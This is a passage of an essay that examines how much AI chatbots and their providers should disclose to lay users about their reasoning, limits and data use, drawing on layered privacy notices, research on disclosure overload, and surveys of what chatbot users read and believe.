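# Matching the Depth of AI Self-Disclosure to What Lay Users Understand

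## What AI systems disclose about themselves, and to whom

AI self-disclosure is what an AI system, or the company that provides it, tells users about the system's reasoning, its limits and its use of their data. It ranges from a few hedging words in a chat window to a privacy policy or technical report many pages long. Most of its recipients are lay users, who have no training in AI, law or the subject they are asking about. Decades of research on consent forms and privacy policies give reason to doubt that such people understand more when they are told more, and chatbot companies now face the same problem.

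Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache almost every day for two months and takes ibuprofen for it most mornings, and she asks what could be wrong. The chatbot replies that frequent use of painkillers can itself cause headaches, and suggests that she see a doctor or pharmacist about cutting down. The reply is sensible, but she might want to know whether it came from a medical web page the system had just looked up or from patterns it learned in training, and whether her mention of ibuprofen determined the answer. She might also want to know how often such answers are wrong, and what the system would have needed to know about her blood pressure or her other medicines. The company now has her health information, so she might ask how long it will keep her words, whether its staff can read them, and whether it will train future models on them.

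### Reasoning, limits and data use

Her questions about where the answer came from concern the system's reasoning. Many current models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and chat products often show a summary of it that the user can click to open. She can also ask the model why it gave that answer, and it will write an explanation after the fact. The trace and the explanation can both mislead her, since neither necessarily reflects what produced the answer.

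The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies that make purely automated decisions about people, with legal or similarly serious effects, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, restated that duty in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679*. A chatbot's remark about headaches would not normally count as such a decision, so companies can largely choose how deeply to explain most chatbot answers.

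Disclosures about limits tell users what the system gets wrong or cannot do. The most common is the standing disclaimer, a line near the text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. It is the same whether the user asks for a capital city or a drug dose. Some answers also include a statement of uncertainty, in words ("this is probably...") or occasionally as a percentage. System cards, the long technical reports that developers publish when they release a model, give far more detail. They typically describe how the developer tested the model and what the tests found, including error rates and unsafe behaviour. Researchers, journalists and regulators read them, but a woman asking a chatbot about ibuprofen for her headache is unlikely to. Even if she did, she would have to work out what a benchmark score implies for her question.

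Data use covers how long the company stores the text she typed, who sees it, and what else the company uses it for. Companies disclose this mainly in privacy policies, which tend to be long for AI products. Users can also learn about data use from settings, such as a switch that keeps conversations out of training or a temporary mode that leaves no entry in the chat history. A switch labelled "improve the model for everyone" implies that the company trains on conversations. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* describes a free tier of ChatGPT supported by advertising, so a user of that tier has reason to ask whether her headache will influence the advertisements she sees.

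### The model in conversation and the company in a document

The model generates new explanations and expressions of uncertainty in each conversation, while people at the company write the disclaimer, privacy policy and system card in advance, and every reader gets the same text.

Only the model can answer follow-up questions. If the woman does not understand why painkillers would cause headaches, she can ask again, ask for shorter words, or say that she takes only one tablet a day and see whether the answer changes. Someone reading a privacy policy has no such way to find out what "legitimate interests" means. Data protection authorities recognised the value of answering questions before chatbots were widely used. For disclosures made by telephone, the Article 29 Working Party listed explanations by a real person, who can take questions, alongside recorded messages with options to hear more.

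The document's advantage is that the company has checked it and can be held to it. A chatbot asked whether it stores conversations may answer fluently from outdated training data or describe a different version of the product. Privacy notices have a milder form of this problem. *Layered Policy Design*, an entry in the Privacy Patterns catalogue of design solutions, warns that several versions of one policy can come to contradict each other unless the company updates them together. Each time a model paraphrases its provider's policy for a user, it creates another version that nobody at the company reviews.

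### Shown, read, comprehended, acted on

A company can show a user a text without her reading it. She can also read it without understanding it, or understand it without acting well on it. People often treat these four separate events as one.

In the headache case, the company showed its privacy policy by linking to it on the sign-up page. A record that she clicked "I agree" does not establish whether she opened the link and read the policy. From here on, comprehension means that she can answer questions about the disclosure correctly and apply it to a case. She might be asked, for example, whether the company may train on today's conversation if she leaves her settings alone. Perceived understanding is her own feeling of having understood, and it can be high when comprehension is low.

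The right response to a disclosure about training data depends on what the user wants. If she would rather keep her health information out of the data, she needs to find the switch and use it. If she understands the arrangement and does not mind, leaving the switch alone is just as good, so the number of people who change a setting is a poor measure of how many understood it. The right response to a disclosure of the system's limits is harder to define. A user may rely on the system too much and accept a wrong answer, or may read the disclaimer and then reject a correct answer, in which case the warning has not helped.

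Legal duties are easiest to enforce at the first of these steps, showing people the information, because it leaves evidence. The GDPR obliges a company to "provide" information, and the Article 29 Working Party took this to mean that the company must actively hand the information over or point people directly to it, so that they need not search for it among other terms. The Working Party also wrote that most existing customers "will only glance over" a message about changes to a privacy notice, and concluded that companies must work harder to get such messages noticed. In earlier recommendations to Google, summarised by Mondaq, it said that users could not be expected to read an update to the terms of service to learn of important new uses of their data.

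### Informed consent and the layered notice

People usually judge disclosure by the standard of informed consent, which comes from medicine and medical research. Informed consent is agreement by someone who has been told the relevant facts, has understood them and is free to refuse. A signed form proves none of these, though it is often the only record anyone keeps. The same idea applies to data, but consent is only one of the grounds on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data, and the company must inform people whichever ground it relies on. A user may therefore be entitled to an explanation of a practice she cannot veto. She still needs to understand it to object, delete her history or take her question elsewhere.

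A privacy notice has to be short, plain and uniform in format for people to take it in, but complete to satisfy the law. The Center for Information Policy Leadership's *Ten steps to develop a multilayered privacy notice* argues that no single document can do both. A layered notice therefore puts a short summary on top, with the full text one or more clicks below. The Center, a think tank at the law firm Hunton & Williams, credits itself with the concept and the prototype. The idea was in official use by December 2002, when the US health department confirmed in *Are covered entities permitted to give individuals a “layered” notice?* (2002) that organisations bound by the federal health privacy rule could place a short summary of patients' rights over the full notice, provided that the full notice contained everything the rule required. The department hoped that more people would realise the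 notice contained important information, a more modest aim than getting them to understand it.

International backing followed within a year. Australia's privacy commissioner drafted the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Projet de resolution pour ameliorer la communication au sujet des pratiques* (2003), with the French, Dutch and Greek authorities among the co-signatories, and the conference adopted it in Sydney that September. Hunton & Williams' lawyers recalled in *Familiar Concept of Multilayered Notices May Prove Helpful in NTIA’s Multistakeholder Process* (2012) that the idea was a very simple opening notice, limited to six topics and linked to a detailed legal one. A workshop in Berlin in March 2004 produced a memorandum on how to put this into practice. In November, the European authorities endorsed the idea in the Article 29 Working Party's *Stellungnahme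 10/2004 zu einheitlicheren Bestimmungen über Informationspflichten* (2004), an opinion on harmonising what companies must tell people.

The opinion set out three layers:

- A short notice gives the identity of the company, the purpose of the processing, anything else that fairness requires people to know at the outset, and directions to further information. On a very small screen it could shrink to a few words, and in some settings to a pictogram.
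- A condensed notice adds who receives the data, whether answering is compulsory, what choices and rights people have, and whom to contact. The authorities wanted it laid out as a table, so that people could compare companies.
- A full notice contains everything that national law demands.

A company could lawfully use the short notice as long as all the layers together met the legal requirements, which made the scheme attractive to business. Government Technology's *European Union Issues Guidance on Privacy Notices* stressed at the time that consumers formally lost no information. It was less clear whether they understood any more. The Article 29 Working Party described user tests from MSN, Microsoft's internet service, in Germany and Hong Kong. Participants preferred the layered notices to conventional ones and judged them more customer-friendly, but readers can like a short notice and still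 misunderstand what the company does.

When the GDPR replaced the older directive, the Article 29 Working Party acknowledged an "inherent tension" between telling people everything and telling them concisely. It again recommended layered notices, this time to avoid "information fatigue", and was more specific than before about the top layer. This should cover the purposes, the company's identity, the user's rights, the processing that affects people most and any processing that could surprise them. A chatbot user may well be surprised that a stranger could read the conversation, or that a future model could be trained on it. The Working Party also recommended "just-in-time" notices, which appear when a particular fact matters, such as a line beside the box that asks for a telephone number. It suggested, but did not require, that companies test their notices on users before launch. According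 to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Launch of the EDPB 2026 Coordinated Enforcement Action (CEF) on Transparency*, 25 European authorities are taking part this year in a joint check on how organisations inform people about their data.

AI products have adopted layered notices, perhaps without much thought about the format's history. For example, a one-line reasoning summary that expands into a longer text is a layered notice about an answer. The disclaimer and the system card fit this format less well, since one is a single sentence and the other a technical report, with little between them that a lay user could use.

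### How many people this concerns

About half of US adults are potential readers of these disclosures. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use AI chatbots, and 44% use ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% use a chatbot every day, including 4% who do so almost constantly, and another 25% use one less often. The share of users was 33% in 2024, according to Guskin and Schreier (2026) in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, but Pew has since changed the wording of the question, so the size of the rise is approximate. In October 2026, the Polish trade site Press.pl carried OpenAI's count of about 1.2 billion people worldwide using ChatGPT each week.

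Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, and use is more common among people with higher incomes. Searching for information is a leading purpose. One in ten adults have turned to a chatbot for emotional support, and in doing so may type things they would tell few others. Six in ten adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so they see an AI system's claims without opening a chatbot.

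Few of these people regard themselves as experts. Gottfried and colleagues found that only about one in five adults feel extremely or very confident in using a chatbot, a share that falls to 6% among those 65 and over. Even someone who is good at getting answers from a chatbot may not know where the text goes afterwards. Roughly seven in ten, however, expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and majorities of non-users give privacy and possible inaccuracy among their reasons for staying away. Many people therefore care about at least two of the three objects of disclosure, data use and limits. Surveys of attitudes cannot show whether they learn anything from what companies currently provide.

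Deciding how deep each disclosure should go for lay users takes evidence of what they understand at each depth and what they go on to do. The woman with the headache might need only one fact about her data, that the company will train on her words unless she changes a setting. She might need a sentence specific to medicines about the limits of the answer, and perhaps just a link to the page it drew on to explain its reasoning. She might need more if a short version would leave her confidently mistaken. Neither her own preference nor the company's record of what it showed her can settle how much she needs.

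## Why more disclosure can produce less understanding

Adding a true and relevant sentence to a privacy policy often fails to make users better informed, and can even leave them less informed. Lawyers, economists and psychologists have suggested several reasons for this. Some concern whether people read the text at all, and others concern what happens when they do. Shortening the text would help with some of these problems but could make others worse.

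### Time

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year.

McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites, which ran from 144 to 7,669 words, and took 2,514 as typical. At 250 words a minute, a policy of that length takes ten minutes to read. The audience measurement company Nielsen counted the sites people visited in a week or a month but not in a year, so they scaled up the monthly figures, allowing for repeat visits, and arrived at 1,462 sites. They assumed that people read each policy once. Using lower and higher values for policy length and number of sites, they estimated that reading would take 181 to 304 hours a year. It would take longer if people compared the policies of rival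 sites before choosing one, and less time if many sites shared a policy.

The estimate covers all the policies a person encountered on the web in 2008. Someone who uses one or two chatbots could read their policies in well under an hour, so time alone does not explain why she doesn't. But finding information in a policy can take longer than reading it. McDonald and Cranor also asked 212 people to find the answers to five multiple-choice questions in one of six policies. For policies of about 2,500 words, the median time was 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice as long as it would take to read the same text straight through.

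### Working memory

Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, starts from the small capacity of working memory. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) explains that the demand on working memory depends on both the amount of information and how many elements a person has to keep in mind together because each affects the others. Part of this load is intrinsic to the material, and the rest is avoidable load from poor organisation or needlessly difficult presentation.

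Suppose a chatbot company trains on a user's conversations unless she turns a setting off, but trains on any answer she has rated regardless of the setting. To work out what will happen to her question about headaches, she has to consider the setting, the rating and the exception together. If the policy defines "rated" three screens further down, she also has to remember the rule while she looks for the definition. An editor can remove that second difficulty by moving the definition next to the rule, but the first will remain until the company adopts a simpler rule.

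Extra explanation can add avoidable mental load. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews evidence that teaching methods that work very well for beginners can stop helping more experienced learners, and sometimes harm them. A fully worked solution saves a beginner from searching fruitlessly for the method. An expert already has a method and must check the worked solution against it, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. Researchers have replicated the effect many times, mostly in teaching. A recent meta-analysis described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* drew on 60 studies.

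This makes it hard to write one text for everybody and complicates the idea of a lay user. A nurse with a headache doesn't need an explanation of how painkillers can cause one, but she may need as much help as anyone else with the rule about training data. So the right depth for one reader can differ between parts of the same disclosure.

An answer's length is a poor guide to the load it puts on a reader. Wang and colleagues examined more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health for signs of difficulty, such as users repeating a request or asking what an answer meant. Longer answers were not consistently associated with more difficulty. In the conversations about money, they were associated with more requests for clarification when they were dense with content words, and with fewer otherwise. The data are observational, and these signs miss users who misunderstand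 without noticing.

### Overload and accumulation

The best-known general attack on disclosure as a legal remedy is Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They surveyed rules on loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and much else, and concluded that laws requiring disclosure regularly fail to improve people's decisions. A central part of their argument is the "quantity question", which covers the problems of overload and accumulation.

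Even a single disclosure can overload people. One of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples is the Miranda warning, which American police give to suspects before questioning them. It averages 96 words, but a psychologist they cite put the most that people can process at under 75. Few disclosures are as short as the Miranda warning. Lawmakers still keep adding to disclosures because they can always imagine someone whom one more fact would help, and they have no good criterion for leaving a fact out. Asking the public what to include does not help much. In one study Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 76% of patients wanted to hear of any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare.

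Accumulation comes from the number of disclosures a person receives. They illustrate it with a day in the life of "Chris Consumer", who reads everything the law puts in front of him. That includes the warnings on his pills and his toaster, the towing company's charges, the terms of two news sites, a two-page form about a flu shot and a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice. He falls asleep over his mortgage papers and reaches the evening's football game midway through the third quarter. Any one of these texts might be manageable, but he doesn't have time for all of them.

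*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) compares people's attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who requires a disclosure leaves a little less attention for the others, and has no reason to take that into account. Similarly, a chatbot company can shorten its own notice, but it can't control the cookie banners and terms of service that its users have learned to click away. It can also add to the problem by putting the same warning under every answer.

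The vignette about Chris is an argument by illustration, and McDonald and Cranor's 244 hours is the closest thing to a measurement of how disclosures accumulate. Neither supports abandoning disclosure altogether, which is roughly the position Ben-Shahar and Schneider reach. In The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of short responses to them, Ginger Zhe Jin accepted that documenting disclosure's pitfalls was valuable but doubted that they justified dismissing it universally. Ryan Bubb, reviewing their later book in *TMI?*, objected that they had replaced a presumption in favour of disclosure with one against it, when the better response was to test which disclosures work.

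### The transparency paradox

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) doubts that shortening a long privacy notice can leave users better informed. She argues that if a policy sets out every flow of data with its conditions and exceptions, people are unlikely to read it, let alone understand it. If the company condenses the policy to something like a nutrition label, the short version omits the details most likely to matter, such as which business partners receive the data, what they have promised to do with it, and how the company anonymises it. She calls this the transparency paradox, in which a notice is rarely both understandable to users and accurate about the company's practice.

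Her main example is online advertising. The arrangements are so complicated that she suspects most website owners who use the advertising networks could not describe them. They also change constantly, so even an accurate notice would soon be out of date. A free chatbot that carries advertisements could have a similar problem. "We share limited information with partners" is easy to read, but the woman with the headache cannot tell from it whether an advertiser will learn of her headache.

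The paradox matters less when one plain fact determines what the user should do. For example, telling a user that the company will train on this conversation unless she changes a setting leaves out a lot, but probably nothing that would change her choice. Brevity is riskier when a missing detail would change her mind, and a company should be able to identify those details before it shortens the disclosure.

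### Feeling informed

A user can learn little or nothing from an explanation, and she can also come away believing that she understood more than she did.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write down step by step how each one worked, and then to rate themselves again. The ratings fell because many people found they could not produce the explanation they thought they had. The illusion was much weaker for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. If the same holds for AI, readers should be more likely to overestimate their understanding of disclosures about a system's reasoning than of a plain statement about data storage.

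Rozenblit and Keil began with people's existing beliefs about their own knowledge, so the drop in ratings doesn't show that reading an explanation inflates those beliefs. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that AI explanations do increase people's sense of understanding, which people then mistake for an ability to influence the outcome. In their example, a user keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad result, although the result depends on things she cannot influence. Their claim is plausible but needs evidence from elsewhere, because this is a position paper that reports no experiment.

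This mistake could happen in the headache conversation. The chatbot may correctly explain how frequent painkiller use can cause headaches, and the woman may understand the explanation. She may also feel that she now knows why the chatbot gave her this answer, even though she hasn't learned whether it drew on a medical page or on patterns from training. This could leave her worse off than if she had read nothing, because she would have little reason to ask if she thought she already understood.

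### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether people read at all. The figures are invented.

Suppose a company puts four facts in a long notice. Of its users, 2% open the notice, half of those reach any given fact, and 60% of those understand it. The average user learns 4 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024 facts, or about one fact for every 42 users. Suppose the company instead puts just one of the facts in a sentence beside the box where people type. If 90% of users see the sentence, 60% of those read it, and 80% of those understand it, the average user learns 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43 facts, 18 times as many as from the notice.

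Then a researcher brings people into a laboratory and makes everyone read. Half of them understand each fact in the long notice, and 80% understand the single sentence. People now understand more from the long notice, an average of 2.0 facts compared with 0.8.

| | Facts in the text | Facts learned when users can ignore it | Facts learned when everyone must read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice | 4 | 0.024 | 2.0 |
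| One sentence at the point of use | 1 | 0.43 | 0.8 |

Both results can be true of the same two texts. Laboratory studies measure what people learn once they are reading, but on a live website the result also depends on how many people start. A trial that requires participants to read can therefore find that they learn no more from a shortened notice, or even learn less, when the shorter version would do far better in ordinary use.

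Under these assumptions, better writing could do little to improve the long notice's results. Even if everyone who opened it understood all four facts, users would still understand an average of only 0.08 facts, because 98% of them never see the text. Without better writing, 36% of users would have to open the notice for it to match the sentence, and records of how often people open real policies suggest that this is unlikely.

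The single sentence omits three of the four facts. If the company gave each fact its own sentence at the right moment, the average would rise to 1.73, but only if users read the fourth as readily as the first. If the share who read each one fell from 60% to 15%, users would learn no more from four sentences than from one. The calculation also treats all facts as equally important. If one of the omitted facts is that staff may read the conversation, a user who learned only about the training setting may have missed what mattered most to her.

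Ben-Shahar gives a real example of the gap between laboratory and field. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned a mortgage disclosure by experimenting with different templates, and he agrees that the new form was admirably improved and scored well in tests. At closing, however, borrowers receive at least 50 forms, including the Bureau's. Bubb's advice to test disclosures is still sound, but some of the tests have to let people ignore the disclosures.

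### What consent requires

What a company owes its users is a separate question from how many facts they learn. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill addressed this question of obligation in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They objected to the common picture of information as a substance that a doctor passes to a patient, so that passing more must inform her better. They argued that consent depends on communication, which succeeds only if the speaker says something relevant and true in terms that the particular listener can follow. They also argued that consent can never be fully specific, since any description of a treatment leaves something out. By their account, a company that publishes a complete but unreadable policy has not yet communicated with its users.

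The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of medicine in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, of a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. They did, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, which are those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, or that the doctor should know this patient would. It added that a doctor does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she cannot reasonably be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding her signature on a form.

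Montgomery won because her doctor had left out a fact that mattered, so the court was asking for more relevant information as well as less incomprehensible information. Ben-Shahar and Schneider show how hard it can be to separate the two. They reproduce a list of more than two dozen possible side effects of aspirin, including hepatitis, giant hives and a rupture in the stomach wall, and ask which of them a doctor should mention.

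A doctor can look at the patient and ask what worries her. Patients also have protections that do not depend on what they understand. Nissenbaum thinks medical consent works mainly because people trust the system of long training, licensing, peer oversight and professional codes behind it. Online, she argues, protection depends entirely on the individual agreement. The *Montgomery* standard may therefore be too low for a chatbot company, whose users have fewer safeguards when they misunderstand.

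### Readers other than the user

Defenders of long disclosures can reply that lay users are not the only audience. If journalists, regulators and consumer groups read the full text, they can expose bad practices and force companies to improve, which benefits everyone.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider were not persuaded by this argument. They say expert readers may be too few to discipline a company, and the company may be able to treat them differently from other customers. They cite an arbitration clause from the cable company Comcast that let customers opt out by notifying the company. The few who read the clause could escape it, but this did nothing for the rest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that consumer groups can get information without a legal mandate, and often rely on their own product tests and on customers' reports.

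That last objection is much stronger for toasters than for data practices. A consumer group can test a toaster, and it can also ask a chatbot a thousand medical questions and count the errors, but it cannot easily find out how long the company keeps conversations or whether staff read them. McDonald and Cranor use the economists' term "credence attribute" for a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using a product. Outsiders depend heavily on what the company states about such qualities.

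A published statement also gives regulators something to enforce, which can protect customers even if none of them have read it. McDonald and Cranor write that American companies had no general duty to post a privacy policy, but once they posted one, the Federal Trade Commission could act against them for breaking it. The Commission also pursued Cartmanager, a supplier of online shopping software that had no privacy policy of its own, for renting out customer lists in breach of its clients' promises.

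The reply is therefore a good reason to keep the full text, at least for data use. But it does not show that the full text informs lay users, who learn from an expert's reading only if somebody tells them what the expert found. Suppose a newspaper reports one fact from the long notice in the earlier calculation, the story reaches 5% of users, and half of those users learn the fact. The average user then learns 0.025 facts from the newspaper, about as many as from the notice itself.

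Publishing everything also has a legal drawback for users. In another response in The Regulatory Review, Lauren Willis argued that the deeper problem is the law's willingness to let firms use disclosure to bind people to terms they would not ordinarily expect. A regulator can use a chatbot company's disclosures against it, but the company can also use them against the woman with the headache, on the grounds that it told her.

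## What people read, believe and ask again: records and surveys

In the illustrative calculation, 2% of users opened the long notice. Researchers who have tracked people on real websites found far fewer.

### Who opens the text

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 potential buyers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs what a buyer may do with the program, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

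This was a lenient measure, which Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) describe in an earlier working paper on 66 companies. They used a month of clickstream data from 45,091 households, listing every page a person opened and the time spent on it. They set aside visitors who had come for other reasons, such as finding a manual, and counted a shopper as having opened the licence if she stayed on the page for at least one second. Only 0.1 to 0.2% of shoppers did, however strictly the researchers defined a shopper. If 0.2% of users opened the long notice in the earlier calculation, they would learn an average of 0.0024 facts per user, or one fact for every 417 users.

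The same data bear on the argument that a few careful readers protect everyone else, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted. In one well-known worked example about prices, a third of buyers had to be informed for competition to protect the rest. Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software company to add maintenance and support, a term that favours buyers, to its licence. They found that the company would do better to lose every shopper who read the licence than to add the term, and that this would probably still hold with ten times as many readers. The result does not rule out other pressures on companies, such as concern for reputation.

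*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used clickstream data to test whether more shoppers read a software licence when the seller displayed it more prominently. Prominence had little effect, and the few who did read the licence were equally likely to buy regardless of its terms. A chatbot company therefore seems unlikely to get many more users to read its privacy policy by making the link more prominent.

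People can also ignore text that is in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Sovern reports in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that 98% of the 543 participants, all undergraduates in a communications class, missed these clauses.

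IBTimes UK reported that 74% of students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. All students saw the terms of service, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read about 210 words at the 250 words a minute that McDonald and Cranor assumed. In the end, 97% agreed to the privacy policy and 93% to the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that the students who refused had spent 30 seconds longer reading the policy and 90 seconds longer reading the terms.

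Information overload predicted less reading, which fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, though people may blame overload for skipping text they wouldn't have read anyway. Undergraduates joining a new social network have little at stake, so a smaller share of people may miss an outrageous clause when the decision matters more to them.

### What AI companies' documents contain

A chatbot user who did open the privacy policy would find a long and difficult text. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected privacy documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. The collection included 74 versions of nine providers' privacy policies. For the other two, Google and Meta, the researchers used only supplementary documents about AI services, because those companies' general policies cover much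 besides AI. They compared the policies with figures that earlier researchers had published for websites and other software.

| | Other software | AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2,178 words (2019) | 3,346 words (all versions) |
| Median length | 1,522 words (2019) | 2,901 words (all versions) |
| Median US school grade needed to read it | 13.2 (2019) | 15.7 (2025) |
| Sentences with at least one vague word | 72% (2021) | 75% (2025) |

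The AI policies were 53.6% longer on average, but AI may account for less of the difference than this suggests. The companies in this sample are among the best known in the world, and popular software already had longer policies than the rest in 2018, at about 3,200 words on average. The AI policies are only about 5% longer than that. Tao and colleagues deliberately chose an old baseline because more recent policies for ordinary software may already cover AI features, though those policies may also have grown for other reasons.

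A grade of 15.7 corresponds to the later years of college. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a short, evasive sentence scores well. The count of vague words, such as "might" and "sometimes", detects some of the evasion that the formula misses. A company can use these words honestly when a practice varies, but they still leave the user without an answer. Mistral, for example, once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, and later changed this to "good practices". Users cannot tell whether the filtering changed too.

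The privacy policy is also only part of what a user would have to read. Alongside ten current privacy policies, Tao and colleagues found 52 other documents on privacy, including help articles and legal addenda. Anthropic alone had 24 help articles.

All this matters more because the facts a user needs are not easy to find. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to find out what the companies do with conversations. They used the versions in force in May 2025 and accounted for a change Anthropic made that September.

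The woman with the headache would have found only partial answers to her questions about her data. King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' conversations by default. They had to infer this in some cases, because Amazon's privacy policies did not mention training, and Google and Meta wrote only that they could use conversations this way. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chat interface. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review some conversations. Google asked users not to enter anything "you would not want a reviewer to see", which is hard to do when asking about one's health. Anthropic kept conversations for five years, or for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, while Meta said it would keep information for as long as it needed it. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and sensitive personal data before training.

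In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out practices that the company described in a linked document or an FAQ. King and colleagues had to read six documents to cover OpenAI. They found the work challenging as researchers and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers. They noted that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the linked documents.

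Even careful readers can take different information from the same terms of use. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the terms for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms separately and filled in the same 59-item form. In 57 cases, only one of them reported a piece of information, and in another 29 they reported different information. They then settled the answers with a colleague who had experience of legal terms. Some of these differences were probably slips, but a lay user reading alone has no one to catch such mistakes.

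Pandit and colleagues also found that all six services disclaimed warranties and none gave any assurance that its answers would be accurate. These disclaimers disclose limits, but companies write them to protect themselves, and they don't help the woman judge how much to trust an answer about ibuprofen.

Companies revise these documents often, and several did so while King and colleagues were studying them. The details above describe 2025, and users can check their account settings for the current rule. The default seems to have lasted until at least mid-2026, when DuckDuckGo's *Survey* included the statement that most AI chat services train on conversations unless users opt out.

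### What users believe

Few users will have read any of this, but they still have beliefs about what happens to their conversations. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 15 of them (7%) had opted out of having their data used for training.

This is partly because 71% did not know they could opt out. But three-quarters of those who did know had left the setting unchanged. Of the ten practices and risks in the survey, training worried people least, and 74% were only slightly concerned about it or not at all. Many of those who kept the default may not have minded it.

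Some of them, however, misunderstood what the setting does. Malki and colleagues showed everyone a mock-up of a settings page and asked what would happen if they switched training off. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the switch would do nothing. If people who did not know had guessed at random, they would have chosen the two wrong answers about equally often, so the gap suggests that many users believe opting out also undoes past training.

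People had similar expectations of deletion. Seventy-six percent expected the company to erase their chat history permanently as soon as they deleted it, although OpenAI's standard practice at the time was to keep deleted chats for 30 days. Forty-three percent expected the model to lose what it had learned from their chats, immediately or within days. This mistake could affect what people type. The woman with the headache might describe her symptoms freely because she plans to delete the conversation afterwards, but deleting it will not remove anything the model has already learned.

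The share of people who know about training at all is harder to establish. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 76% said they had already heard that a company may use chat histories to train its models. DuckDuckGo, the search engine company, polled 1,944 US adults in June 2026 and reported that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, so at most 47% knew.

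DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in the result because it offers a rival chat service, Duck.ai, which it promotes in the same article as a private alternative. But the two surveys could differ this much even if DuckDuckGo's was unbiased. DuckDuckGo's respondents included people who never use AI, while Malki and colleagues recruited regular users, over 70% of whom had completed higher education. DuckDuckGo's statement was also more specific. Someone can know that companies sometimes train on chats without knowing that most do so by default.

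Both surveys told people a fact and asked whether they had known it. This does not test comprehension, because anyone can say yes. When Malki and colleagues tried out their questions, some people did not know what training a model meant, so the researchers added a definition at the start of the survey. They still suspect that many of the 76% were thinking of companies using data to improve their apps in some general way.

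Fewer people knew about other uses of their conversations. In the British survey, 40% had heard that a company's staff might read chats. In the American survey, 25% knew that courts or the police could demand chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. Yet 32% of the AI users in DuckDuckGo's sample said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor.

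People's accounts of their own reading are even less reliable. Malki and colleagues found that about 24% of their respondents said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. They note that this is higher than several earlier studies found, and that fewer than 1% of people in one UK study clicked on the privacy policy. They suggest that some respondents were counting simplified notices or FAQs. Bakos and colleagues had the same doubts about surveys of students, including one in which 60% claimed to skim or read parts of a contract before agreeing to it.

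### Asking again

Users who do not understand a chatbot's answer can ask again, which conversation researchers call repair. Chat histories record these requests, so studying them does not depend on anyone's memory. Wang and colleagues at the British firm Stripe Partners looked for two kinds of repair in chat histories from July to October 2025, which US users had agreed to share for payment. About 43,100 of the conversations concerned finance and 41,500 concerned health, and more than 95% of them were with ChatGPT rather than Gemini.

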